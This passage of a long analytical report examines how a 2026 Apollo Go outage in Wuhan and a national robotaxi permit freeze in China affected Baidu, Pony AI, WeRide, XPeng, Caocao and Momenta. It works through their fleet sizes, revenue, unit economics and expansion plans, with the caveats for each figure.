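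The two accounts may describe different legal stages, if the August rides were a passenger trial and not yet a pilot business. Apollo Go may also have scaled back again in the autumn, or the official may have been referring only to areas yet to reopen. 虎嗅网 itself reports both that some areas have gradually resumed service and that the company is still preparing for a commercial return. In all three cases, Apollo Go had not restored the citywide service it ran in March eight months after the outage.

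### The third quarter

Baidu's November 16 results include better news from elsewhere. The fleet covered about 34 million autonomous kilometers in the third quarter, and driverless orders in Shenzhen rose about 170% from the previous quarter, 杨 reports. 杨's summary and 虎嗅网's analysis both give the distance, the number of cities and the growth in Shenzhen, but neither includes a ride count for the whole service.

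Distance is a poor substitute for rides because it includes test drives, trips with a safety driver and the empty stretches between passengers, but it can at least show whether the cars were driving more than before. Baidu reported a running total of over 300 million kilometers on February 26 and over 350 million on August 18. If it rounded both down to the nearest 10 million, the fleet drove between 40 and 60 million kilometers in those 173 days. At that rate, it would drive 21 to 32 million in a period as long as the third quarter, so 34 million would be an increase.

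This calculation assumes that each total ran up to the day Baidu published it. If the August total stopped at the end of June, the earlier pace was 30 to 45 million kilometers per quarter, and the third quarter was not unusual. The distance figures are consistent with a recovery but do not prove one.

The Shenzhen figure is more informative, mostly because it shows that growth there could not have restored Apollo Go's ridership by itself. An increase of 170% means that orders reached 2.7 times their previous level. Even if all of Apollo Go's roughly 1 million driverless rides in the second quarter had taken place in Shenzhen, that growth would have brought the total to only 2.7 million, short of the first quarter's 3.2 million. Apollo Go operates in many other cities, so Shenzhen's real contribution must have been much smaller, and a full recovery by September would have required large gains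 elsewhere too.

It is also unclear what produced the growth. Baidu expanded its Shenzhen service area and added pickup and drop-off points during the quarter. 虎嗅网 points out that Baidu did not publish the number of cars in the city, the orders per car or the revenue, so outsiders cannot tell whether each car became busier or Baidu put more cars on the road. Discounts for new customers can also raise orders temporarily. Shenzhen may also have been among the unnamed cities where Apollo Go had cut back in the spring, in which case part of the 170% would be a rebound.

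Apollo Go has had permission to run paid driverless rides in Shenzhen's Pingshan district since June 2023, so Shenzhen is not a new market that grew quickly. Baidu has yet to show that a second large Chinese city can reach Wuhan's old level of business in less time and for less money.

The number of cities is even less useful to investors. Apollo Go's "global footprint" grew from 26 cities in February to 28 in August, while rides fell by more than two-thirds, and then to 30 in October. A city where a few cars are being tested counts the same as one with a full commercial service, and Wuhan's closure did not visibly reduce the total.

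Baidu said in August that Apollo Go had made "steady progress with its global expansion". The service was starting tests in London and Hong Kong and had begun charging for driverless rides in Dubai. The statement was about new places, so it doesn't conflict with the damage in China, where the company had built most of its business.

### New managers and goals

In June 2026 Li Yuxin, who had run consumer AI products at Baidu, moved to its Intelligent Driving Group to become Apollo Go's head of product. Several Chinese outlets reported the appointment, though Baidu never formally announced it. The outlets said Apollo Go previously had no dedicated product head, and separate teams handled the passenger app, operations, customer service and launches in new cities.

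That arrangement may help explain why stranded passengers in Wuhan had different experiences when they called for help. But no source shows that Baidu made the appointment because of the outage, and the job also suits a company trying to win more customers in Shenzhen. Li Yuxin reports to Wang Yunpeng, who has led the driving group since November 2023 and was still in charge a year after Wuhan's breakeven announcement, so Wang does not seem to have lost the job over the outage.

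According to the hundred-day commentary, the group's chief scientist, Chen Jingkai, had also announced a departure. The commentary gives no reason, and on its own it is weak evidence that the departure was linked to Wuhan.

The same commentary describes a change in goals, from accumulating test kilometers and permits to earning a positive gross margin. Part of this change came before the outage. Baidu promised investors in November 2025 that more cities would reach positive unit economics, and in August 2026 Li listed "bring more cities to unit economics breakeven" among the priorities for the second half of the year.

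On the third-quarter call, Li went a little further, saying that Apollo Go would concentrate its resources on the cities with the strongest demand and commercial potential and make fuller use of its fleet. This is a reasonable response to losing Wuhan, since a company that earns more from each car needs fewer new permits to grow. But any robotaxi company whose technology had begun to work and whose investors wanted a profit would probably do the same, even without losing Wuhan.

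### What Baidu told investors about safety

Baidu's main safety figure is how often its cars' airbags deploy. As of the end of June, its fully driverless cars had averaged one deployment about every 14.4 million kilometers, Li said on the August call. If that average covers the whole distance they had driven, which Baidu put at over 240 million kilometers, there were about 17 deployments.

Airbag deployments are a useful measure of serious crashes because they are easy to count and hard to dispute, but they capture almost none of what went wrong in Wuhan. A car that stops in the fast lane of an expressway does not set off its airbags, and a car hit from behind usually doesn't either. About 100 cars could block a city's main roads for hours without adding to the number of deployments.

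Li made the broader claim on November 17, at a business summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum, that robotaxis in service have a safety record about ten times as good as that of human drivers, according to 凤凰网's *李彦宏：自动驾驶安全性约为人类司机10倍* (2026). The article does not specify how safety was measured or whose robotaxis were included. Even if the claim is right about crashes, it leaves out the risk that a single fault will stop a whole fleet, which has no real equivalent among human drivers.

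Baidu addressed that risk in general terms. Li told investors in August that the company had carried out "a systematic review" to make its driving systems more robust and its operating procedures more rigorous. It had also improved its choice of pickup and drop-off points, partly to keep cars from stopping in unsuitable places. But Baidu had not published the details of its corrections by early September, FintecDaily reported, and did not answer questions that a Chinese news outlet sent on August 26 about the repairs and the return to Wuhan. There was no public explanation of what cars in the reopened districts would do if they lost their connection again.

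## Did the freeze slow Pony AI and WeRide in China?

Pony AI's robotaxi fleet grew from 1,446 vehicles in late March 2026 to 2,768 at the end of September, and the company raised its year-end target during the freeze. WeRide's fleet also grew, so the fleet numbers don't show the predicted halt. But Pony AI's figures count cars that have left the factory, and both companies' latest totals include cars abroad, so neither total shows how many cars were permitted to carry passengers in China. The clearest sign of a delay is in expansion to new cities. In April, Pony AI was preparing to enter Changsha and Hangzhou. By November, it had begun deploying cars in Hangzhou but did not list Changsha.

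### The fleets from March to October

Pony AI's fleet grew by 330 vehicles between March 25, six days before the Wuhan outage, and May 24. Caixin (2026) put the fleet at 1,446 on March 25, and Caixin Global reported over 1,700 vehicles by May 24. *PONY AI Inc. Reports First Quarter 2026 Financial Results* (2026) gives the exact later total, 1,776, in a footnote.

The table shows Pony AI's results for three quarters and WeRide's for the third quarter. Pony AI's second-quarter figures come from its *Unaudited Financial Results for the Second Quarter* (2026), and its third-quarter figures come from *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026). WeRide's figures come from its *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

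| | Robotaxi fleet | Robotaxi revenue | Operating loss | Fleet target for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony AI, Q1 | 1,776 (May 24) | $8.6 million | $58.3 million | over 3,500, up from 3,000 |
| Pony AI, Q2 | 1,975 (June 30) | $12.1 million | $65.7 million | over 3,500 |
| Pony AI, Q3 | 2,768 (September 30) | $17.8 million | $68.7 million | 3,500 |
| WeRide, Q3 | over 2,300 (October 31) | over $14.9 million | about $55 million | none given |

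WeRide's operating loss here is its gross profit minus its operating expenses. The loss would have been larger if departing employees had not given up share awards that WeRide had already recorded as an expense. Reversing that expense produced an unusual gain, which helped cut administrative expenses from 100 million yuan to 14 million.

Pony AI added about 5.5 cars a day between March 25 and the end of June. That is almost exactly the pace it needed in March to reach 3,000 by the end of the year, so the freeze did not put the fleet behind its original schedule. From July to September, as permits were returning, the pace rose to 8.6 a day. The freeze may have held the fleet back until then, but the factories may also have been speeding up anyway, as they had to do to meet the higher target of 3,500. To reach that target, Pony AI needs another 732 cars in the fourth quarter, or about eight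 a day.

The company raised the target on May 26, nearly a month after Bloomberg reported the freeze. According to TTNews, it had just reported first-quarter revenue of $34.3 million, compared with the $21.7 million analysts had expected on average. The division that makes computers for delivery robots, street sweepers and similar machines contributed more to the company's growth than robotaxis did. Its sales rose by $11 million from a year earlier, while robotaxi revenue rose by less than $7 million.

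Pony AI also raised its goal for 2026 robotaxi revenue from three times the 2025 level to more than 3.5 times. Its 2025 robotaxi revenue was about $16.7 million, so the new goal is roughly $58 million. It had earned $38.4 million by the end of September and needs about $20 million more in the fourth quarter, slightly more than the record it set in the third. Both goals looked within reach in November, although the company had by then dropped "more than" from each.

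WeRide's Chinese fleet is harder to track. Caixin Global put it at about 800 cars in late March and about 1,000 by the end of April, but those numbers appear in an AI-generated summary beside the article. The summary also misdates Pony AI's May count to 2025, so its figures may be unreliable. Even if they are right, Bloomberg reported the freeze only on April 29 and its starting date is unknown, so WeRide may have added most of the 200 cars before the freeze began.

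WeRide's later counts are global. It had over 2,300 robotaxis on October 31, 26% more than three months earlier, which implies about 1,800 at the end of July. About 400 of the July cars and 600 of the October cars were in the Middle East. That leaves around 1,400 and 1,700 elsewhere, mostly in China if WeRide's European and Singaporean fleets are still small. The Chinese fleet probably kept growing after April, but 1,700 is an upper limit on its size in October.

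### How the fleets grew without new permits

The simplest explanation is that a car can join the fleet before it has a permit. The footnote that gives Pony AI's exact count in May describes 1,776 vehicles as "produced". In August, the company's chief financial officer, Leo Wang, also referred to "approximately 2,000 vehicles produced" on the *Second Quarter 2026 Earnings Conference Call* (2026). Factories could keep making cars while the freeze stopped cities from approving them. Pony AI added 199 vehicles between May 24 and June 30, when the freeze was in force throughout, and could have built them all without receiving a new permit.

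Pony AI wrote in its second-quarter results that "all of our seventh-generation" robotaxis were in daily service, which seems to contradict this, and named the three carmakers that build them. But on the call the same day, its chief executive, James Peng, said that three seventh-generation *models* were in daily service. The written version probably also means every model, and a model can be in service while hundreds of its cars are waiting in a depot.

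A company also has good reason to expand its fleet before it has the permits. Tiancheng Lou, Pony AI's chief technology officer, told analysts that regulators everywhere allow a small fleet first and a larger one after the small one has proved safe. An operator that waits for approval before ordering cars would lose months at each step.

Pony AI's accounts provide a rough check on how many of its cars were earning fares. It reports service revenue separately from product revenue, which includes sales of cars to partners. In the third quarter, it had 168.9 million yuan of service revenue, and its trucks brought in 120.4 million yuan, mostly from carrying freight. If all the truck revenue was for services, robotaxi services brought in at most 48.5 million yuan.

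Pony AI's fleet averaged about 2,370 vehicles over the quarter, so this comes to no more than 222 yuan per car per day. Its Shenzhen cars averaged 338 yuan a day in February, according to MarketBeat. At that rate, the whole fleet would have earned about 74 million yuan in fares over the quarter. Some of the gap may come from less busy cities or from cars whose fares go to partners, but a large number of cars not yet carrying paying passengers would have the same effect.

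By the same calculation, at least 59% of Pony AI's robotaxi revenue in the third quarter probably came from selling cars. Leo Wang confirmed in August that the company books this revenue when it delivers a vehicle to a partner. Robotaxi revenue doubled between the first and third quarters, but because it includes these sales, the increase is weaker evidence of a growing taxi service than it appears.

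Earlier permits explain another part of the growth. Pony AI attributes its wider service in Guangzhou to a demonstration operation permit it received in April 2026. Its cars had entered the central district of Haizhu by May 26, and by August they also covered parts of Tianhe, Huangpu and Panyu. The company gives only the month of the permit, so the city may have granted it shortly before the freeze or just as it began, but in either case Pony AI could open new districts in May under a permit it already had.

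Conditions also differed from city to city. Pony AI reported in November that it had added "newly permitted" driverless cars to its service in Shanghai's Pudong district, which suggests that some cars there had to wait for approval. In Shenzhen, it had extended an existing service to the airport and two ports by August. Pony AI did not give separate fleet counts for these cities, so outsiders cannot compare how quickly each one approved cars.

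Cars outside China needed no Chinese permit. Pony AI says its June total covers its global fleet, and it had begun sending cars to foreign partners by then.

Passengers were using Pony AI's service more, at least at the start of the freeze. Its average weekly paid orders from April 27 to May 24 were 119% higher than in January. This growth could come from cars that already had permits in March, because the company says orders rose every month from the start of the year.

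The sources don't show how much each explanation contributed, because neither company's results include a monthly count of cars with permits in each Chinese city. The evidence is strongest for cars built in advance, since Pony AI describes its fleet that way in a footnote. Building cars in advance is also enough to explain how the fleet count could grow during a real freeze.

Hu warned that the freeze could set the industry back by "up to a year or more." He was wrong about the number of vehicles, since Pony AI's fleet nearly doubled in six months. He may have been partly right about when those vehicles could start operating, but permits began to return within three months, so a delay of a full year would need some other cause.

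### Changsha, Hangzhou and WeRide's home market

Pony AI's planned openings in new cities are a better test of the freeze's effect than its fleet. China Daily reported in March that the company aimed to have robotaxis in more than 20 cities worldwide by the end of 2026, about half of them in China. Pony AI already served Beijing, Shanghai, Guangzhou and Shenzhen.

Pony AI had not opened in Changsha or Hangzhou by August 18. Peng told analysts that day that the company planned to enter both during the year, along with more cities in the Greater Bay Area, the region around Guangzhou, Shenzhen and Hong Kong. Permits had started to return about a month earlier.

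By November Pony AI had begun deployment in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin, an island district of Zhuhai. *小马智行2026年三季度营收2.99亿，同比增长75.2%* (杨, 2026) describes the work there as "deployment and testing", so Hangzhou probably had no public service yet. Pony AI did not list Changsha among the places where it had started.

The Hangzhou project moved forward after permits resumed, which fits a delay caused by the freeze. It is less clear whether the freeze delayed the Changsha project. The local government may have been slower to approve the cars, or Pony AI may have decided that they would be more useful in Chongqing. The company has not announced that it canceled the Changsha project.

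The three new places brought Pony AI to seven locations in mainland China, still short of about ten. The November version of the target only requires it to have *begun deployment* in 20 cities, so it could get closer quickly by putting a few test cars in each new city.

WeRide concentrated on Guangzhou, where it is based. By the third quarter its robotaxis served all of Tianhe and Haizhu and the core of Huangpu. Registered users rose 143.5% in three months, and each car in China averaged 21 orders a day. WeRide said its Guangzhou service had reached positive unit economics. It also said the wider coverage would support further growth, but it set no target for the number of cars in China.

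WeRide's order numbers in China are hard to reconcile with its revenue. Over 90% of its robotaxi revenue came from abroad, so if the total was close to 100 million yuan, China brought in 10 million yuan at most. A fleet of 1,000 cars completing 21 orders a day each would complete about 1.9 million orders in a quarter. WeRide would then have earned at most roughly 5 yuan an order, while Pony AI's cars in Shenzhen earned about 15 yuan an order.

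WeRide may charge very low fares or share much of the money with partners. It is at least as likely that only some of its Chinese cars were in paid service and that the average of 21 orders a day covers only those. At that rate and 15 yuan an order, about 350 cars would bring in 10 million yuan in the quarter. WeRide's Chinese fleet may well have grown through the freeze, but the company still earned very little of its income in China in the autumn.

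### What 394 yuan a day measures

Pony AI's best-known figures from before the freeze are 25 orders and 394 yuan per car per day in Shenzhen. iChongqing's *China’s Robotaxi Sector Advances Commercialization as Key Players Hit New Milestones* (2026) is misleading in calling the 394 yuan "net income" and in describing the number of orders as "stabilizing" at 25.

The 394 yuan ($57) a day per car is net revenue, as China Daily and MarketBeat both report. Net revenue is usually what a company takes in after discounts and refunds, but before costs such as electricity, insurance and staff. Net income is what remains after all costs. If 394 yuan had been each car's daily net income, a fleet of 1,446 would have made more than 200 million yuan a year in profit.

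The figure also comes from a single day, Sunday, March 22, when Pony AI set the record. February's average is a better guide to normal business, though it still covers only one month in one of the company's strongest cities. The cars earned more on March 22 because they completed more orders and earned more per trip, about 15.80 yuan compared with 14.70.

Pony AI said in May that its discounted fares were higher than those of the cheapest ride-hailing services and that demand was still strong. That makes the Shenzhen result more encouraging than if the company had won orders with deep discounts.

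Pony AI announced that it had reached unit-economics breakeven in Guangzhou in November 2025 and in Shenzhen in February 2026. It has since said that when it renewed the insurance on its seventh-generation cars, the premium per car fell by 19%, to about 40% of the premium for a taxi with a human driver. Lou said that daily operations need only three people for every 100 robotaxis, partly because the cars can find a charger and park by themselves.

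A robotaxi that comfortably covers its electricity, insurance and cleaning could still lose money once the company subtracts the cost of replacing the car. Pony AI hopes to bring the cost of a complete vehicle in China below 230,000 yuan by mid-2027. Spread evenly over five years, 230,000 yuan would be 126 yuan a day, more than a third of the revenue that a Shenzhen car averaged a day in February.

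### Breaking even per car and losing money overall

Pony AI's measure also leaves out the costs of head-office research, starting in new cities and expanding abroad, according to 虎嗅网's *小马智行2026年Q3营收2.99亿元创新高，Robotaxi收入同比增长165.4%但盈利未转正* (2026). These costs make up most of the company's spending. Its operating expenses in the third quarter were 513.9 million yuan ($76.6 million), including 402.7 million for research and development.

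If all 2,768 cars had worked every day of the quarter at Shenzhen's February rate and cost nothing to run, they would have brought in about 86 million yuan, or one-sixth of those expenses. Pony AI would have needed around 16,500 such cars to cover all of them, or about 83,000 if a fifth of each car's revenue remained after running costs.

This makes robotaxis look a little worse than they are, since the expenses also support Pony AI's trucks and other products. But it shows why breaking even per car is only a first step. Once each car breaks even, adding another no longer increases the loss, though the company still needs a very large number of profitable cars to pay its engineers.

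Growth helps if those costs stay fairly steady. Pony AI's operating expenses rose only 3.1% from a year earlier in the third quarter, while its revenue rose 75.2%. Its operating loss fell from 274% of revenue to 154%. In dollars, the loss barely changed, from $69.7 million to $68.7 million, and the third-quarter loss was larger than in either of the two previous quarters.

Pony AI's net loss more than doubled to $136.3 million, mainly because its financial investments lost value, so the operating loss is a better measure of how the business is doing. Including equipment purchases, the company spent $78.2 million more cash than it took in during the quarter. At that rate, its $1.15 billion in cash and debt investments would last more than three and a half years.

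WeRide is in a similar position. 凤凰网's *文远知行第三季度收入增长88%创单季新高，经调整亏损扩大22.1%* (2026) points out that the company announced positive unit economics in Guangzhou without publishing the profit or loss per car. WeRide spent 1.45 times its revenue on research, and its loss excluding share-based pay and changes in the value of investments grew 22.1% to 337 million yuan.

WeRide's cash and similar assets fell by about 2.47 billion yuan in nine months, to 4.66 billion. At that pace, they would run out in about 17 months. Its chief financial officer, Jennifer Li, said the money would last more than four years under the current operating plan. The two figures are consistent if the fall included large one-time payments, but WeRide did not publish the operating cash flow needed to check.

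The freeze isn't needed to explain these losses. Before the outage, both companies were already spending far more than they earned, and Pony AI had an operating loss of $58.3 million in the first quarter, which ended on the day the cars stopped in Wuhan. If the freeze kept finished cars waiting, it added to the losses by delaying their fares. But at Shenzhen's February rate, even 500 idle cars would have missed only about 15 million yuan in fares over three months, which is little compared with Pony AI's quarterly expenses.

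### Did Apollo Go's riders switch?

Apollo Go's customers lost service in at least two cities. Besides Wuhan, Hu mentions Dongguan, an industrial city between Guangzhou and Shenzhen, where users complained that the cars had disappeared. Apollo Go was reportedly running safety drills and inspecting vehicles there, and planned to resume service gradually.

Pony AI was badly placed to benefit. It had no service in Wuhan, so passengers there could not switch to it. It was close to Dongguan, but in August Peng still described expanding to more cities in that region as a plan. The freeze also kept Pony AI and WeRide from opening new services in the cities that Apollo Go had left.

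Riders could switch more easily where the services overlapped, as in Shenzhen. Pony AI's orders grew strongly in the spring, but the company said they had been rising every month since January, well before the outage. It also had more cars and covered more of Guangzhou. Apollo Go's orders in Shenzhen also grew strongly in the third quarter, so it was not steadily losing customers to rivals there.

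WeRide's jump in registered users came in the third quarter, when the company was also expanding its service to more of Guangzhou. People can register without taking a ride, and WeRide did not report how many of the new users had used Apollo Go before.

In its May results, Pony AI presented its cars as safer in the situation that had stranded Baidu's passengers. It said they can operate without a network or satellite-positioning signal, and that after a fault they can choose a place to pull over "rather than stop abruptly in the middle of a lane." That may have reassured some riders, but there is no direct evidence that it drew them from Apollo Go. Testing this would require trip data from a city where Apollo Go stopped and a rival kept running, which neither company's results include.

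## What happened to the plans of XPeng, Caocao and other later entrants?

The later entrants mostly kept to the dates they had published before the freeze. XPeng planned to begin trial operations in late 2026, and on October 26 it announced a permit for them covering all of Guangzhou. Caocao had 140 robotaxis at the end of June and more than 250 in early December. Its target of 100,000 relies on purpose-built cars that were not due before 2027, so none were in service when the freeze began. The most likely delay was in Hangzhou, where Caocao began testing without safety drivers about three months after getting approval.

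A freeze on new permits should in theory hurt newcomers most, because companies already running a service can continue while newcomers have to wait. The table shows what each of the three main newcomers needed and received.

| | Before the freeze | Permission needed | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPeng | Testing on public roads, trial operations planned for late 2026 | Demonstration operation in Guangzhou | Citywide permit, with rides by invitation code |
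| Caocao | About 100 cars, "thousands" of purpose-built ones planned for 2027 | Testing without safety drivers, and entry to more cities | Over 250 cars in seven places, purpose-built car at the prototype stage |
| Momenta | Permits in Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi | Road testing in each new city | Shenzhen test permit, purpose-built car with SAIC due in 2027 |

### XPeng's trial in Guangzhou

XPeng had completed more than 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou by its August 24 earnings call, according to Gasgoo's *XPENG Robotaxi completes over 2,000 internal tests in Guangzhou* (2026). The article also gives 2027 as the target for passenger operations, which looks like a delay from the late-2026 plan. But *Xpeng Yoyo* (Schock, 2026), a partly AI-written German article that cites CnEVPost, gives 2027 as the target for running without a safety driver. If XPeng meant that in August, the two targets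 are consistent, with invited passengers in 2026 and fully driverless rides in 2027.

The October permit allows demonstration operation, in which a company carries passengers as a pilot business. Most companies receive permission for only part of a city (郑, 2026, *小鹏获批广州全域L4级Robotaxi示范运营资质*), so approval for all of Guangzhou was unusually generous to a newcomer. XPeng will still open the service district by district. Its cars use cameras but no laser sensors or high-definition maps, which may make it easier to add districts.

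XPeng's service was tiny when the permit arrived. In late October, 郑 put the number of internal test orders at over 2,000, the same figure as in August. XPeng may have repeated an old figure, or its cars may have completed few rides in between. WeRide reports 21 orders per car per day in China, a rate at which 100 cars would complete more than 2,000 rides in a day.

XPeng wants partners to run the large fleets. It expects to earn money from hardware, technology services and a share of fares, according to Monika (2026), in *XPENG receives approval for citywide L4 Robotaxi demonstration operations in Guangzhou*. The Guangzhou trial is meant to show those partners how busy each car is and what the service costs. Under this model, partners would probably bear much of the cost of idle cars in any future freeze.

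The freeze may have delayed XPeng's permit, since the approval came three months after other cities resumed issuing permits. But XPeng still received it within the period it had planned for.

### Caocao's first 250 cars

Caocao announced its goal of 100,000 robotaxis by 2030 on January 22, and by February 11 it had 100 cars in Hangzhou, according to DoNews's *曹操出行* (2026), a dated list of headlines about the company. Its plans grew during the freeze. On May 15 it announced a plan to put 100 robotaxis in Shanghai's Jiading district in 2026. On June 18 it repeated the 2030 target and added a target of 100,000 driverless delivery vans, The Paper reported. A company needs no permit to announce a target, so these plans are weak evidence that Caocao could expand.

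The number of cars is better evidence. Caocao added about 40 robotaxis between February 11 and June 30, or nine a month. It then added at least 110 by December 4, or 21 a month, according to the total in Securities Times's *曹操出行亮相浙江智慧交通博览会* (2026). The faster pace after June would fit a freeze that had been holding the company back, but Caocao may also have planned it all along, since a company that has tested its first 100 cars usually orders more.

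The later growth was largely outside Hangzhou, where the fleet was still 100 cars in late July. By December Caocao was in seven cities and areas, including Suzhou, Zhuhai, Xi'an and Wuzhen. Securities Times names only five of the seven, and Shanghai is not one of those five, so it is unclear whether the Jiading cars have arrived.

If the freeze delayed Caocao anywhere, it was most likely in Hangzhou. In April, the city approved tests without an onboard safety driver, and Caocao began them on July 27, according to Monika's *CaoCao begins Robotaxi testing without onboard safety operator on public roads* (2026). That was six days after Momenta announced its Shenzhen permit. The freeze covered new test projects, so officials may have asked Caocao to wait even though it already had approval. But three months is also a reasonable time to prepare cars and remote-assistance staff, and Monika gives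 no reason for the gap.

The tests were limited to one district, Binjiang, and cars received ride assignments only on request from a designated station. Securities Times reported that in December Caocao was still validating whether its cars could run driverless in Hangzhou and Suzhou. Permits had started to return more than four months earlier, so the freeze doesn't explain that part of the wait well.

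### A car that did not exist yet

Caocao's larger plans depend on the Eva Cab, a robotaxi it is developing with Geely. *China's First Purpose-Built Robotaxi Engineering Prototype Rolls Off the Production Line* (Sia, 2026) reports that the first engineering prototype came off the line in October, which started the testing on real vehicles. Caocao said in April, before the freeze became public, that mass production would begin in 2027, and it gave the same year in August, October and December.

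Caocao may have scaled back its plans for 2027. Hu reported in the spring that the company would deploy thousands of purpose-built robotaxis that year. By late July, Monika described 2027 as the year of "initial deployment", with larger-scale production from 2028. Both could be true if the initial deployment is in the thousands. If it is smaller, the car's development schedule is a more likely cause than the Wuhan outage, since there was no prototype yet.

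The Eva Cab will depend on permits more than Caocao's current cars do, because it could not operate in a city that requires a safety driver at the wheel. It has no conventional driving controls, according to 华尔街见闻's *从无人驾驶到无人运营，Robotaxi开始重算商业账* (2026), an article based on an interview with Zhao Chenhui, the technology chief of Caocao's robotaxi division.

### What 100,000 by 2030 would take

Caocao's 2027 figure is only "thousands", so the growth it needs depends on what that means. If the company has N robotaxis at the end of 2027 and 100,000 at the end of 2030, the fleet has three years to grow:

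yearly growth = (100,000 / N)^(1/3) − 1

| Robotaxis at the end of 2027 | Growth needed each year |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | 268% |
| 5,000 | 171% |
| 9,000 | 123% |

Starting from 5,000, Caocao would need about 13,600 cars at the end of 2028 and 36,800 a year later. It would then have to add 63,000 in 2030. The target is slightly easier to meet than this, because it counts every car deployed up to 2030, including any since retired.

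Such growth is possible for a small fleet. Pony AI nearly doubled its robotaxi count between late March and the end of September, a pace that would multiply a fleet by about 3.5 in a year. But it added only 1,322 cars. Caocao would have to keep up a similar pace for three years, from a larger base, with a car model that has yet to enter production.

Money is a more serious obstacle for Caocao than the freeze was. Caocao has not given a price for the Eva Cab, but at the 204,600 yuan that Baidu quoted for its RT6, 100,000 cars would cost about 20.5 billion yuan (US$3 billion), roughly Caocao's entire revenue for 2025. Its operations generated only 66 million yuan of cash in the first half of 2026, down 80.5% from a year earlier, according to *曹操出行上半年营收103亿* (杨, 2026). That would buy about 320 cars at the RT6's price.

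Caocao will therefore need Geely, lenders or partners to pay for most of the fleet. 华尔街见闻 notes that Pony AI shares the cost of its cars with partners, while Caocao is directly involved in deploying and running its own. Caocao also spent only 105 million yuan on research in the first half. WeRide spent 798 million in the same period, according to 文远知行's *截至2026年6月30日止六个月的中期业绩公告* (2026). The comparison is a little unfair to Caocao, because Geely contributes vehicle engineering and driving technology.

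Caocao has one advantage over the specialists, which is its existing ride-hailing business. Its app had 44.6 million monthly users in the first half of the year and 758,000 monthly active drivers, 凤凰网 reported. A small robotaxi fleet normally means long waits, but Caocao can send a human driver whenever no robotaxi is nearby. It can therefore start in a new city with a few dozen robotaxis, and a limit on fleet size does less damage to its service. Zhao expects robotaxis and human-driven cars to work side by side for a long time.

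### Momenta's Shenzhen permit

Momenta announced on July 21 that it had received a permit to test Level 4 robotaxis on Shenzhen's roads. It already had permits in Shanghai, Suzhou and Wuxi, according to IT之家's *Momenta Robotaxi获深圳智能网联汽车道路测试许可* (2026). The Wuxi permit, from January, covered both road testing and demonstration application, the trial stage at which cars can carry people. The Shenzhen permit gave Momenta access to an important new city but covered only road testing, an earlier stage than the company had reached elsewhere.

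Local rules probably helped Momenta as much as the end of the national freeze did. Shenzhen had just revised its road-testing rules and created a tiered system for managing its roads, according to Gasgoo's *Momenta Robotaxi Obtains Shenzhen Road Testing License* (2026). The city was also encouraging fully driverless tests. Momenta may have had to wait for these changes even without a freeze.

The freeze could have delayed the Shenzhen tests by about three months at most, and it did little to slow Momenta's other work. More than 800,000 cars had its driver-assistance system by July, IT之家 reports, and Momenta uses difficult situations they encounter to improve its robotaxi software. The freeze didn't cover those private cars, so Momenta could keep collecting this data. XPeng and Geely also sell ordinary cars with driver assistance, but Pony AI and WeRide rely more heavily on their own fleets.

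Momenta's next step is a purpose-built robotaxi with the state-owned carmaker SAIC. SAIC will build the car, Momenta will supply the driving system, and SAIC Mobility, the carmaker's ride-hailing arm, will run the service (新浪汽车, *Momenta获深圳L4级Robotaxi道路测试许可*, 2026). SAIC Mobility announced the project in July at an artificial intelligence conference in Shanghai (Monika, *SAIC Mobility starts purpose-built Robotaxi project, targets 2027 debut*, 2026). The companies have promised a debut in 2027, which could mean a public unveiling well before mass production. SAIC Mobility launched the project only as the freeze was ending, so any delay will probably come from engineering or production.

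### Hello and the smaller ride-hailing companies

Hello's December 2025 accident in Zhuzhou reportedly sent two people to the hospital, Hu wrote. Its service there was suspended months before the Wuhan outage, so the outage did not cause the suspension.

Two other ride-hailing companies, Ruqi and T3, had started robotaxi services before the freeze or kept them going through it. T3 had permits in Nanjing and Suzhou by the end of 2025 and ran pilots there with and without safety staff. Ruqi's service covered parts of Guangzhou and Shenzhen and the Hengqin zone in Zhuhai as of June 30, 2026, according to 第一财经's *如祺出行上半年亏损收窄超四成* (2026). In August Ruqi said it planned to reach 100 cities within five years and build a fleet of more than 10,000 cars with partners.

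Robotaxis have contributed very little to Ruqi's revenue so far. The segment that combines them with marketing services brought in 1.17 million yuan in the first half of the year, or 0.03% of the company's revenue. Chen Liteng, an analyst quoted by 第一财经, said policy, hardware costs and complicated traffic make such services difficult to expand. Hardware costs and traffic have little to do with permits.

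### Did established operators pull ahead?

Pony AI and Caocao both expanded their robotaxi fleets during the freeze, and Pony AI's fleet remained about 14 times the size of Caocao's from March to the end of June. This suggests that the freeze did not favor companies with large fleets, since Pony AI would then have pulled further ahead. The comparison is rough, because Pony AI counts cars produced and Caocao counts cars deployed, and neither figure shows how many had permits.

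The established operators had a clearer advantage in being able to get more rides from the cars they already had. WeRide's ride revenue in China rose about 140% from the first quarter to the second, and average daily orders per car rose 24%. The freeze was in force for at least two months of the second quarter. XPeng could not grow in this way because it had no public service yet.

That head start mattered most in Guangzhou, where WeRide and Pony AI were already serving several central districts by the time XPeng got its permit. XPeng now has to win passengers who have had months to get used to its rivals. But the freeze added little to that lead, because WeRide and Pony AI were ahead before it began and XPeng had not planned to start until late in the year.

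When Bloomberg asked about the return of permits in July, WeRide welcomed a "clear, stable and predictable regulatory environment", according to The Star. Baidu and Pony AI did not respond. Predictability arguably matters more to newcomers, who have to commit money to a factory or a new model years before they know which cities will let them operate.

### Idle cars and unbuilt cars

An idle car costs its owner money every day. Pony AI says its Shenzhen cars broke even in February on revenue of 338 yuan a day each. 华尔街见闻 reports that the break-even figure includes depreciation on the car and its driving equipment, electricity, insurance, maintenance, remote assistance and parking. Over the 83 days between Bloomberg's first report and Momenta's announcement, a similar car left idle would have missed about 28,000 yuan (US$4,100) in revenue.

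The owner's loss would be smaller, because a parked car uses almost no electricity and needs less maintenance. It still loses value, at about 126 yuan a day for a car costing 230,000 yuan, or 10,500 yuan in 83 days. The loss per idle car is therefore between 10,500 and 28,000 yuan, or 10.5 to 28 million yuan for a fleet of 1,000. If cars wear out mainly through use, some of this depreciation is only postponed.

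The freeze could have cost Caocao money by slowing the tests of its current cars. Zhao says the company is using the results to design the Eva Cab, and engineers have to be paid while they wait. The Eva Cab has not been built, so the freeze did not cost it any fares. Caocao spent about 580,000 yuan a day on research in the first half of the year, so extending all of that spending by 83 days would cost 48 million yuan. That is an upper limit, since the figure includes research for the ordinary ride-hailing business. Leaving all 140 of Caocao's robotaxis idle for the same period would have cost less than 4 million yuan.

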